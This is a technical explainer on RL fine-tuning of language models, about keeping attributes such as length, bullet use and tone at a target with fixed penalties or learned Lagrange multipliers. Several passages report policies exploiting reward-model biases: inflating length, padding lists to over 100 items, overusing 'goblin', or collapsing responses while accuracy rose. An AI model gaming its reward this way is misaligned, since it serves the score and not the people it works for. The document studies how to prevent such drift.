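# Holding Output Attributes at a Target During RL Fine-Tuning With Learned Lagrange Multipliers

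## Output attributes that drift during RL fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, in most cases, to imitate example answers. The model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use RL fine-tuning to make chatbots more helpful and to make models better at mathematics or programming. Along with the score, training also changes properties of the text that no one set out to change, such as the length of an answer, its tone or the share of it in bullet points. Length can more than double within a single run.

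### One step of training

In each step, the model receives a prompt, x, and samples a response, y. In RL terms, the model is a *policy*, π(y | x), which is a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) defines the state as the text so far and the action as the choice of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Treating the whole response as a single action is simpler and loses little when the response is scored only once, at the end.

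That score is the *reward*, r(x, y). For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the final answer with the known one. An open question has no reference answer, so developers train a *reward model*, a second network that scores responses. They train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another AI system has marked one as better, without recording why. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that y₁ is preferred to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives a high probability to the preferences in the data. RL with a reward model trained on human judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

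A raw reward is hard to interpret, since 0.7 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. The update therefore uses the *advantage*: how much better a response scored than expected. Two algorithms dominate, and they differ in where the expectation comes from. PPO (proximal policy optimization) usually trains a value function, a further network that predicts the reward, and subtracts the prediction. It also limits the size of each update, by removing the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) needs no value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

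Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four responses receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update then raises the probability of every token in the first two responses and lowers it for every token in the last two.

One more term keeps the policy near its starting point. The *reference model* is the model as it was before RL fine-tuning, and the *KL divergence* measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from it. Training maximizes

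E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β is the price of moving away. The best possible policy for this objective has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point: π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

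### Why the reward moves an attribute

A *nuisance attribute* is a measurable property of responses, g(x, y), that training should leave unchanged or hold at a chosen level. The measures are often crude. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters for length, exclamation marks for enthusiasm and pairs of asterisks for bold type. Drift is a change in E[g], the average of g over many prompts and responses.

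A nuisance attribute is similar to a spurious feature, but not the same. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the true quality of a response does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. Length is often not spurious by this definition, because a hard question may need a long answer. A developer can still call length a nuisance attribute, without a theory of what makes answers good, after deciding that average length should stay where it is, or go to a stated level, whatever else training does.

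An attribute can drift because the reward model scores it, and even a small preference can have a large effect. Suppose the reward model scores a bulleted answer 0.2 higher than an equally good answer without bullets. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If 20% of the reference model's answers have bullets, about 65% of the optimal policy's answers will.

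An attribute can also drift when nothing in the reward favors it, because it tends to occur in successful responses. The advantage applies to the whole response, so training reinforces whatever habits the high-scoring responses happen to share. For example, the reward functions for list answers in *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) gave credit for including the right answer and did not penalize extra items. Some of the models ended up writing lists of more than 100 items.

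The KL term only partly prevents this drift. It penalizes overall divergence from the reference model and has no separate penalty for any one attribute, so a policy can use most of the divergence it is allowed to change the length of its outputs.

### Length and style in RLHF

In an early study, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models and found that outputs got longer in all three settings tested. Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on long-form question answering with human labels, from 203 to 257 on technical questions scored by upvotes, and from 59 to 94 on dialogue with synthetic preferences. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, they grouped outputs into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards only within each range. The remaining gain was 2% of the total for long-form question answering, 53% for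 technical questions and 27% for dialogue. The technical answers had started close to the length limit, so there was less room to increase reward by lengthening them.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a chosen length. In three settings, the resulting policies won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons against the starting model, while ordinary PPO had won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but length alone doesn't explain the gain in the first setting. The length-rewarded policy there averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL term prevented padding and repetition, so the policy had to add content to make its answers longer.

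In the first setting, tripling the KL coefficient β cut length from 230 tokens to 120, but reward also fell, from 0.25 to −0.06. In the dialogue setting, the same change gave a length of 97 tokens, compared with 94 under standard PPO. None of the interventions tested brought length back to its starting value.

These were small models with weak scorers. The question-answering reward model picked the answer people preferred 61.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 indicate that better reward models have changed the problem more than solved it.

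Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced how reward models acquire preferences for particular attributes. In a sample of 2,500 examples from the training data of four reward models, when only one of two answers had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to amplify one attribute and leave the rest unchanged. Reward models and language models acting as judges favoured the more structured version in 89.5% of cases and the wordier one in 60.1%. Across five attributes, their choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For lists, the reward models disagreed with the majority only about 15% of the time, the lowest rate of the five, so people evidently share much of that preference. Since a developer may still want fewer lists than readers prefer, there is good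 reason to separate the developer's decision from the question of whether the reward model is biased.

Reward models face a harder test when style conflicts with substance. The benchmark RM-Bench, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes it, rewrites each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Its hard split pairs the better answer in a plainer style with the worse answer in a more elaborate one. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that five reward models averaged 52.5% accuracy on that split, barely above chance. The same models averaged 32.8% on a test set of style conflicts that the paper built from Arena Human Preference 140K, a collection of human preferences between answers. Because this set contains only conflicts, it doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary pairs, but conflicts are where a policy can gain reward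 through style without improving the substance of its answers.

Liu and colleagues then trained models with one of these scorers, using GRPO. Answers from Qwen3-4B grew by about a fifth, from 274 to 331 words, and those from Llama-3.2-3B grew from 301 to 318. Qwen's answers barely improved in quality, with an independent AI judge rating them 4.24 before training and 4.29 after, on a scale of 1 to 10.

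### Drift in both directions

Output length does not always grow during RL fine-tuning. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each model chose between a wrong answer and a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). A scorer unaffected by length would pick the correct answer equally often in both versions, but none of the five did. An older model favoured padding, while several newer ones penalized it because their makers had overcorrected for verbosity when curating the training data. The five models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty.

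*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng et al., August 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that response length can drift in either direction. The researchers used GRPO for 400 steps to train the same 7-billion-parameter model under different rewards. The model had to reason in writing before answering multiple-choice questions about sound clips. When the reward covered only the right answer and the right format, average response length held for a while and then fell to nearly nothing. Accuracy still rose from 65.2% to 75.2% on one benchmark, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the collapse. When the researchers added a reward for meeting a list of criteria about the reasoning, with no penalty for length, responses grew without bound and became unstable, since a longer trace can satisfy more criteria.

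A third run added a fixed length penalty, and response length stayed within a narrow range. The penalty was a reward term, 1 − length/256, with weight 0.15. It does not steer length toward 256 tokens, although the settings list that number as the "target reasoning length". Each extra token lowers the reward by the same amount whether the response has 50 tokens or 500, and the constant 1 cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Length settled where the penalty happened to balance the criteria's push toward longer responses. Yu and colleagues tried four weights and chose the one that gave the best overall accuracy.

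Length is easy to monitor, but other attributes can drift unnoticed until users complain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which scored outputs with creature words above outputs without them in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that prompt. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. A method that holds a named attribute at a target would not have helped until someone identified goblin mentions as an attribute to measure.

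### Target, band and limit

Controlling output length can mean several things, which require different mathematics. An exact target requires the average length, E[g], to equal a number b. Setting b to the reference model's own average allows no drift in that average. An upper limit requires only that E[g] ≤ b, which suits a developer who worries about cost and doesn't mind short outputs. A band combines two limits, keeping the average between a floor and a ceiling.

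An upper limit of 300 tokens would not have prevented the collapse in the audio runs, because a response of near-zero length satisfies it. The collapse would have violated a floor, a band or an exact target. Moskovitz and colleagues, who constrain reward-model scores instead of length, describe the general trade-off between equality and inequality constraints. With an equality, the training procedure must keep adjusting the pressure on the attribute to hold it in place. With an inequality, the pressure can fall to zero once the attribute is on the permitted side, which makes optimization simpler but leaves the attribute free to drift further in the permitted direction.

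Putting a target value in the reward does not guarantee any of these aims. In question answering, Singhal and colleagues used a reward that depended only on length and was highest at 156 tokens. The policy's outputs averaged 118 tokens with the KL penalty and 167 without it.

### Where a developer can intervene

One way to reduce drift is to retrain or edit the reward model so that the attribute no longer earns reward. Liu and colleagues edited its final layer, and the drift shrank: Qwen finished at 285 words, 11 above its start, and Llama at 291, 10 below. Those are good results, but neither length was a target chosen in advance. Removing the preference also doesn't affect attributes that grow only because successful outputs tend to have more of them.

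Another method is the *fixed penalty*, which subtracts a term proportional to the attribute from the reward, r − c·g, with the coefficient c fixed before training. Lamparth and colleagues penalized length in GRPO at three strengths, including zero, with four runs each. Average length fell from 204 tokens at zero to 170 at the strongest. Accuracy on the free-form question set TriviaQA also fell, from 0.56 to 0.41, and the confidence expressed in the answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, both stayed at the level of the untrained base, so the penalty caused these changes, not RL itself. The harm comes from putting any pressure on length, so a more precise method may cause it too. The developer also can't tell from a coefficient such as 4 or 8 how long the answers will be, which makes it hard to reach a target length.

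The remaining option is to set a target for the attribute and let training find the penalty weight. The developer maximizes expected reward E[r] subject to a constraint on the attribute's average, either E[g] = b or E[g] ≤ b. The weight on the attribute, its Lagrange multiplier, rises while the average is above b and falls while it is below. In principle, this gives the direct control over the attribute's level that a fixed penalty lacks, but the weight now changes during training along with the policy it is meant to steady. It is an open question whether a learned weight brings length, formatting or tone to a stated level and keeps it there, and whether training is any steadier than with a well-chosen constant weight.

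## Why a fixed penalty rarely lands on a target

With a fixed penalty on an attribute g, training maximizes

E[r] − c·E[g].

The coefficient c is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of g. If g counts tokens and c is 0.001, an answer that is 100 tokens longer needs at least 0.1 more reward to make up for the penalty. Training lengthens answers when each extra token adds more than 0.001 reward and shortens them when it adds less. The final average length therefore depends on how much reward extra tokens add, which nobody knows before training.

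In the earlier bullet-point example, a reward preference of 0.2 raised the share of bulleted answers from 20% to 65% at β = 0.1. With a penalty of c on each bulleted answer, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of bullets by exp((0.2 − c)/0.1). The share is then 40% at c = 0.1 and 20% at c = 0.2, and a developer who wants 30% needs c ≈ 0.146. If the reward model's preference is actually 0.3, that same penalty gives 54%. If the preference stays at 0.2 but the developer halves β, the share is 42%.

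Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties in deep learning. They say that some levels can't be reached with any coefficient, that finding a suitable coefficient takes a lot of work, and that a penalty lets training sacrifice something that should be required in exchange for gains elsewhere.

### Levels that no coefficient reaches

Their example of an unreachable level is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. Because this is a minimization problem, the penalty is added instead of subtracted. As x grows over this range, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best permitted x is the largest one, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5 that is π/6, or about 0.52.

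The fixed-penalty version minimizes cos x + c·sin x and drops the limit. The second derivative, −cos x − c·sin x, is negative inside the range, so the curve is concave and its lowest point lies at one end. The objective equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Any c below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin x = 1 breaks the limit. Any c above 1 gives x = 0, where sin x = 0 is well within the limit but cos x is at its maximum. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no coefficient gives x = arcsin ε.

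Setting the penalty weight to the problem's true Lagrange multiplier doesn't help. For ε = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.577, the weight at which the slopes of the two terms cancel at π/6. But with that weight, the penalized curve has its maximum at π/6 instead of its minimum.

When Ramirez and colleagues let the multiplier adapt during the run, they recovered arcsin ε at all eight levels they tried. They needed a PI controller to damp its updates, because plain updates either oscillated or stopped at an endpoint. Learning the weight therefore does not guarantee a solution. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an RL problem in which no weighted sum of rewards produces the optimal policy, and notes that classical primal-dual methods can fail there too.

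For language models, whether a fixed coefficient can hit the target depends largely on the KL term. In the bullets example, every share strictly between 0% and 100% has its own coefficient. The same is true of any attribute if β is positive and the policy can represent any distribution, because raising c then lowers the attribute's average smoothly. Without the KL term, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the best response to each prompt, which can switch abruptly from long to short at some value of c. Different prompts switch at different values, which smooths the average. Real policies are neural networks trained for a limited number of steps, so none of this is guaranteed. Still, the usual difficulty is probably finding the right coefficient rather than the lack of one.

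### The cost of finding a coefficient

To show how much work the search takes, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits while keeping at most half of its weights active. They began with one coefficient that was too weak and one that was too strong, then repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale until the share of active weights was within one percentage point of the limit.

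| Run | Coefficient c | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

A constrained method can solve the same problem in one run, according to earlier work replicated here. The paper also says that overshooting a limit can hurt performance, but this experiment doesn't show that, because training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs.

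Their other experiment does show a drawback of fixed penalties. A linear classifier had to sort 400 points into two classes while giving class 0 an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as penalty coefficients and then as dual step sizes for a learned multiplier. None of the coefficients produced an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left it between 50% and 54%, and the next one, 2.15, raised it to 75% and cut accuracy to 74%. With a learned multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target, at 84% accuracy. The other five were too small for the multiplier to grow enough in the time available.

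The paper acknowledges that a finer search might well find a working coefficient between 1 and 2.15. The learned multiplier settled at 1.83. A fixed coefficient has to be close to one particular value, while the step size for learning the multiplier only has to fall within a wide range. Learning the multiplier added 5% to the running time in this experiment and under 2% in the digit experiment.

Both experiments are easier than RL fine-tuning because the program could calculate the constrained quantity exactly at every step. RL estimates an attribute's average from a batch of sampled responses, and the noise in that estimate feeds into the multiplier. Each trial also takes far more compute when it means fine-tuning a language model. Developers still search over penalty strengths. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tried a range of length-penalty strengths and settled on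 0.33, near the point where weakening the penalty further made answers longer without making them better. For reasoning length, *Leash* (2025) reports a better balance of accuracy and brevity from a learned multiplier than from a constant one.

### How fixed length penalties are built

Most recent work on length penalties concerns reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. The formulas are usually more elaborate than c·g. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use the reward

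1[correct] · (1 − α·σ((n − mean) / sd)),

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the response's length, and σ is the logistic function. The mean and standard deviation (sd) are those of the correct responses to the same prompt. With α = 0.2, a correct response of average length earns 0.90. One that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.95. Since α is below 1, even a very long correct response beats a wrong one.

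This formula has no target length. A correct response gets a higher reward for being shorter than the model's other correct responses, so the standard gets stricter as those get shorter. α sets how strongly training favors short responses, but the final length has to be found by experiment. With α = 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to competition mathematics problems fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, with a 1% loss of accuracy. The effect also varies with the problems. Compared with training at α = 0, α = 0.2 cut token use by 77% on grade-school problems and 22% on the much harder AIME competition. Arora and Zanette list the lack of a precise target length as a limitation of their method.

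Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the target into the reward:

1[correct] − α·|n − b|,

where b is a number of tokens requested in the prompt. They set α to 0.0003, so a miss of 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. During training b varied between 100 and 4,000, which taught one model to follow many targets. On mathematics, average length came within about 3% of the request. On subjects outside the training data the error was 20–40%.

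A fixed coefficient can land close to a target if the penalty uses the absolute value, α|n − b|. If each extra token near b raises the expected reward by s, then each token beyond b adds s to the reward and α to the penalty, so the best length is exactly b for any α greater than s. A squared penalty, α(n − b)², has zero slope at b, so the best length is b + s/(2α), which is off target unless s is zero. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe RL, notes more generally that smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity, while certain penalties with a kink match it at a finite value. Even then, training may stop short of the optimum, or a KL term may shift it, as in the runs where Singhal and colleagues rewarded only closeness to a chosen length.

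L1 also imposes something stricter than a target for the average. A constraint E[n] = 1,000 permits 300 tokens on an easy question and 3,000 on a hard one, but L1's reward penalizes both. Its accuracy was about 1% below that of the same model trained without length targets, and most of the gap came from AIME, where long workings help. A second version treats b as a maximum, with the reward

1[correct] · clip(α(b − n) + 0.5, 0, 1),

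where "clip" confines the result to the range from 0 to 1. A correct response exactly at the maximum earns 0.5, and shorter ones earn more. This version matched the accuracy of the model without length targets. Naver, a South Korean technology company, adopted both rewards for a commercial model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact version, followed by about 100 with the maximum.

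### Why a good coefficient goes out of date

Even a coefficient that works well at step 100 may reduce accuracy by step 1,000. In *Thinking Fast and Right*, Su and Cardie (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with the reward 1[correct] − c·n. Responses averaged about 5,000 tokens at the start and got shorter for roughly 100 steps with only a slight loss of accuracy. Then both length and accuracy collapsed. Early in training, the model could drop repetition without losing correct answers, so almost any positive c encouraged useful cuts. Once the repetition was gone, further cuts removed necessary reasoning, but c stayed the same.

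*PACE* (2026) derives the per-token penalty c above which collapse gives a higher reward. A correct response of L tokens gets a reward of 1 − cL, while an immediate wrong answer gets about 0, so the correct response is better only if c is below 1/L. For a problem that needs 500 tokens, c must stay below 0.002. For one that needs 10,000, it must stay below 0.0001, and at that value 500 wasted tokens on an easy problem reduce the reward by only 0.05. As in the cosine example, the optimum on a single hard problem is either a full solution or no attempt.

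Rising accuracy also changes what a given coefficient does. Under GRPO, a long but correct response can receive a below-average reward once the length term counts, and training then makes that correct response less likely. *SmartThinker* (2026) calculates the largest coefficient that avoids this, for a design in which only correct responses receive a length penalty:

c ≤ error rate / (mean length reward − lowest length reward).

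The error rate and the length rewards are both measured over the group of responses to one prompt. If the error rate falls from 40% to 5% and the spread of length rewards stays the same, the largest safe coefficient falls to an eighth of what it was.

When every response in a group is correct, the coefficient can stop mattering altogether. Arora and Zanette consider rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so GRPO gives the shortest response an advantage of

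(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73,

whatever the value of α. A setting of 0.05 then pushes as hard as one of 0.4, and the more prompts the model masters, the more often this happens. Arora and Zanette avoided the problem by not dividing by the standard deviation. When they did divide, response length fell rapidly and accuracy fell with it.

Several groups now vary the coefficient by rule. Su and Cardie raise it while accuracy is above a reference level and lower it when accuracy drops, which prevented the collapse in their main run. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the penalty for correct responses to problems that the model rarely solves. Both rules protect accuracy, but neither steers average length to a chosen number.

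### When a fixed penalty is the better choice

Ramirez and colleagues' remaining objection is that a fixed penalty makes developers less accountable. If a developer has stated a limit of 300 tokens, raising it to 350 is a visible change. Lowering the penalty coefficient c from 0.001 to 0.0008 may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning. The objection is strong for safety or fairness, where someone outside the project may need to check a promise. It is weaker for tone or bullet points, where a small miss harms nobody.

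Ramirez and colleagues accept this distinction. They advise asking first whether the quantity must stay above, below or within some meaningful threshold. If it is only a soft preference, or nobody can name a threshold, a penalty may describe the problem better. If it is a requirement, the developer should enforce it directly where the problem's structure allows, and otherwise, for large networks, start with a learned multiplier and add damping if it oscillates. They also grant that fixed penalties are simple and often adequate, that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data. Many nuisance attributes fall between the two categories, because a developer can easily name a target, such as the reference model's average length, but could tolerate missing it by 5%. For these attributes, the better method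 is the one that gets close to the target in fewer runs.

Their criticism does not apply to penalties on the violation itself, such as c·max(0, E[g] − b), which is zero as long as the average stays within the limit. In the cosine example, adding c·max(0, sin x − ε) recovers arcsin ε for any c greater than √((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)), which is about 1.73 when ε = 0.5. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly proves that, for its policy updates, any coefficient at least as large as the constrained problem's largest multiplier gives the same solutions as the constrained problem. The proof relies on the constrained optimum also being the optimum of the weighted sum. That condition fails in the cosine example, where the multiplier is 0.577 with ε = 0.5 but the coefficient has to be three times as large.

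Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, choose this kind of penalty for language models because they consider learned multipliers unstable. They keep a model's average harmfulness score below a limit and prove that the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most δ if

c ≥ R_max/δ,

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The argument is short. A policy that broke the limit by more than δ would lose more than R_max in penalties and end up below zero, while the best policy within the limit pays no penalty. This assumes that the best permitted policy has a non-negative average reward. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the coefficient must be twice as large. The bound is also demanding. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 10 tokens, c would have to be 0.1 per token, so an average 100 tokens over the limit would cost ten times the maximum reward.

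Pandit and colleagues chose c by trial and acknowledge that the right value depends on the task. In one comparison, a weight that varied between 3 and 10 during training left many responses to adversarial prompts in the unsafe region. A fixed weight of 30 made every response safe but substantially reduced helpfulness. They attribute the difference to instability from changing the weight, but the fixed weight was also at least three times as large, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the difference.

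Other sources support their worry. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the safe RL library OmniSafe, results are sensitive to the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. Reward suffers if these are too high, and the policy may violate the constraint if they are too low. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that automatic multiplier updates are standard practice despite limited empirical evidence.

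A fixed penalty on violations is unstable near the limit because its effective weight jumps between 0 and c as the measured average crosses b. If holding the average at b takes a steady weight of 3 and c is 30, the penalty will be active in roughly one step out of ten, at ten times the necessary strength. CSPO warns that large coefficients increase the variance of the gradient and can make a policy too cautious. The developer therefore wants a coefficient above the constrained problem's multiplier but not far above it, which requires at least a rough estimate of that multiplier.

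## The constrained problem and what its multiplier means

The multiplier of a constrained problem is the amount of reward that one unit of the attribute is worth when the attribute is at its target. The target, the reward and the reference model determine the multiplier's value, and a short calculation gives it when training includes a KL penalty.

### Text generation as a constrained MDP

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential decisions. It has states, actions, probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. A *constrained MDP*, the subject of Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, adds other quantities that accumulate like the reward and limits the expected total of each. The best policy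 has the highest expected total reward among the policies that stay within every limit.

In text generation, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Together they fully determine the next state, as Moskovitz and colleagues point out. A length constraint adds 1 for every token, so its expected total is the average length. A constraint on bullet points adds 1 at the last token if the response contains any. Without discounting, the expected totals of reward and constraint are E[r] and E[g], so the constrained MDP becomes the problem already stated.

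Unlike an ordinary MDP, a constrained MDP may have no deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the RL theorist Csaba Szepesvári, shows this with a two-state example. In the right-hand state, the only action scores 1 on both the reward and the constrained quantity. In the left-hand state, the agent can stay and score 0 on both, or move and score 1 on the reward but −1 on the constrained quantity. Only the immediate scores count, and the constrained quantity must average at least 0 over all starts. The best policy in the left-hand state stays a third of the time if 60% of episodes start there, and three quarters of the time if 80% do.

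So the best policy has to randomize, and the right behaviour in one state depends on how often the other one comes up. Szepesvári remarks that it is hard to persuade people to accept randomness in many engineering applications, but language models sample their responses anyway. The dependence on the mix of states matters more here. Under a limit on average length, the best response to one prompt depends on which other prompts are in the training set, because all the responses count toward the same average.

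### λ as a price

The Lagrangian subtracts the constraint violation from the reward, with weight λ:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − λ(E[g] − b).

We start with the upper limit and imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ ≥ 0 to minimize L. If the average exceeds b, the opponent can push L towards minus infinity by raising λ. If the average is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = E[r]. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem, and we call its reward P*.

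Now let the opponent commit to a λ first and the policy respond. The best the policy can do is the *dual function*,

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

For a given λ, this is ordinary RL with the reward r − λg, since λb is a constant. D(λ) is never below P*, because the constrained solution is one of the available policies and its violation is zero or negative. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes D, and the difference between that minimum and P* is the *duality gap*.

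Suppose the gap is zero. Write π* for the constrained solution and λ* for the best multiplier. In the Lagrangian, π* scores P* − λ*(E[g] − b), and no policy can score more than D(λ*), which equals P*. Since λ* ≥ 0 and E[g] ≤ b, this leaves only one possibility:

λ*(E[g] − b) = 0.

*Complementary slackness* means that either the average is exactly at the limit or the multiplier is zero. For example, a 500-token limit has a multiplier of zero if the model would average 300 tokens without it.

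To see why λ* is a price, write P(b) for the best reward achievable under a limit b, and lower the limit by a small amount δ. At the old λ*, the Lagrangian of every policy falls by λ*δ, so the upper bound on the reward falls by the same amount:

P(b − δ) ≤ P(b) − λ*δ.

Tightening the limit by δ lowers the best achievable reward by at least λ*δ, and by almost exactly that amount when δ is small and P has a well-defined slope. If λ* is 0.005 per token, cutting the average length by one more token lowers that reward by about 0.005.

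### Why an exact target needs both signs

With an exact target, the multiplier must also be able to penalize an average that is too low, so λ can be any real number. A negative λ turns −λg into a bonus. The audio-reasoning model whose responses shrank to almost nothing would have needed such a bonus to stay at its original length. A band between a floor and a ceiling needs two non-negative multipliers, and at the solution at most one of them is above zero.

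A program that mistakenly lets λ go negative turns an upper limit into an exact target. Consider a limit of 300 tokens and a model that would average 250 without it. The correct λ is zero. If nothing stops λ at zero, it keeps falling as long as the average is under 300, becomes a bonus for length, and lengthens the responses until they average 300 tokens. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, found that an earlier method for constraining language models failed to keep λ from going negative.

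### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

RL fine-tuning often includes the KL term, which makes the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ(E[g] − b).

For a given λ, define the policy

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λg(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and putting the result into the definition of KL divergence gives

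E[r − λg] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β·E[ln Z_λ(x)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_λ).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π_λ is the only policy that maximizes the Lagrangian. π_λ is the usual KL-penalized optimum with r − λg in place of r.

The dual function then has an explicit form, which Huang and colleagues derive for constraints of this kind:

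D(λ) = λb + β·E[ln Z_λ(x)].

A search over every possible distribution of text has become a search over one number. The slope of D is

D′(λ) = b − (average of g under π_λ),

which is the constraint violation with its sign reversed. Moving downhill on D therefore means raising λ when the average is above target and lowering it when the average is below. Primal-dual training makes the same move, but with the average measured on the current policy, which may be far from π_λ.

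The second derivative of D is the variance of g among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance can't be negative, so D is convex and any local minimum is also a global minimum. If responses to the same prompt differ in g, the average of g always falls as λ rises, so exactly one λ meets each achievable target.

With several constraints, Huang and colleagues require that no weighted combination of the attributes depends on the prompt alone. Limiting both word count and character count would nearly break this rule. The two counts are almost proportional, so many different pairs of multipliers would give almost the same policy. The dual function appeared to curve upward around its minimum in a check on real data, which used 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model and a safety score as the only constraint.

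### A worked example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, one for each combination of short (100 tokens) or long (300 tokens) and good or poor. Each has reference probability 0.25. A response gets a reward of 1 for being good and another 1 for being long, and β = 1. Below, λ is the penalty per 100 tokens.

| Response | Tokens | Reward | Probability at λ = 0 | Probability at λ = 0.5 |
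|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, poor | 100 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.134 |
| Short, good | 100 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.366 |
| Long, poor | 300 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.134 |
| Long, good | 300 | 2 | 0.534 | 0.366 |

Without a constraint, the bonus for length multiplies the odds of a long response by e, so P(long) = e/(1 + e) = 0.731 and the average length rises from 200 tokens to 246. A long response has 200 more tokens than a short one and pays 2λ more, which gives

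P(long) = σ(1 − 2λ).

An average of 200 tokens requires P(long) = 0.5, which requires λ = 0.5. A target of 270 tokens, above what training produces by itself, requires λ = −0.37.

P(good) is 0.731 in both columns, so the constraint removes the drift in length without changing quality. That depends on length and quality being unrelated in the reference model. If its probabilities are instead 0.4 each for short-poor and long-good responses and 0.1 each for the other two, good responses tend to be long. Holding the average at 200 tokens then takes λ = 0.78, and the constraint lowers P(good) from 0.83 to 0.66. With this multiplier, the policy meets the target with the smallest possible drop in the objective, but that drop can still be large.

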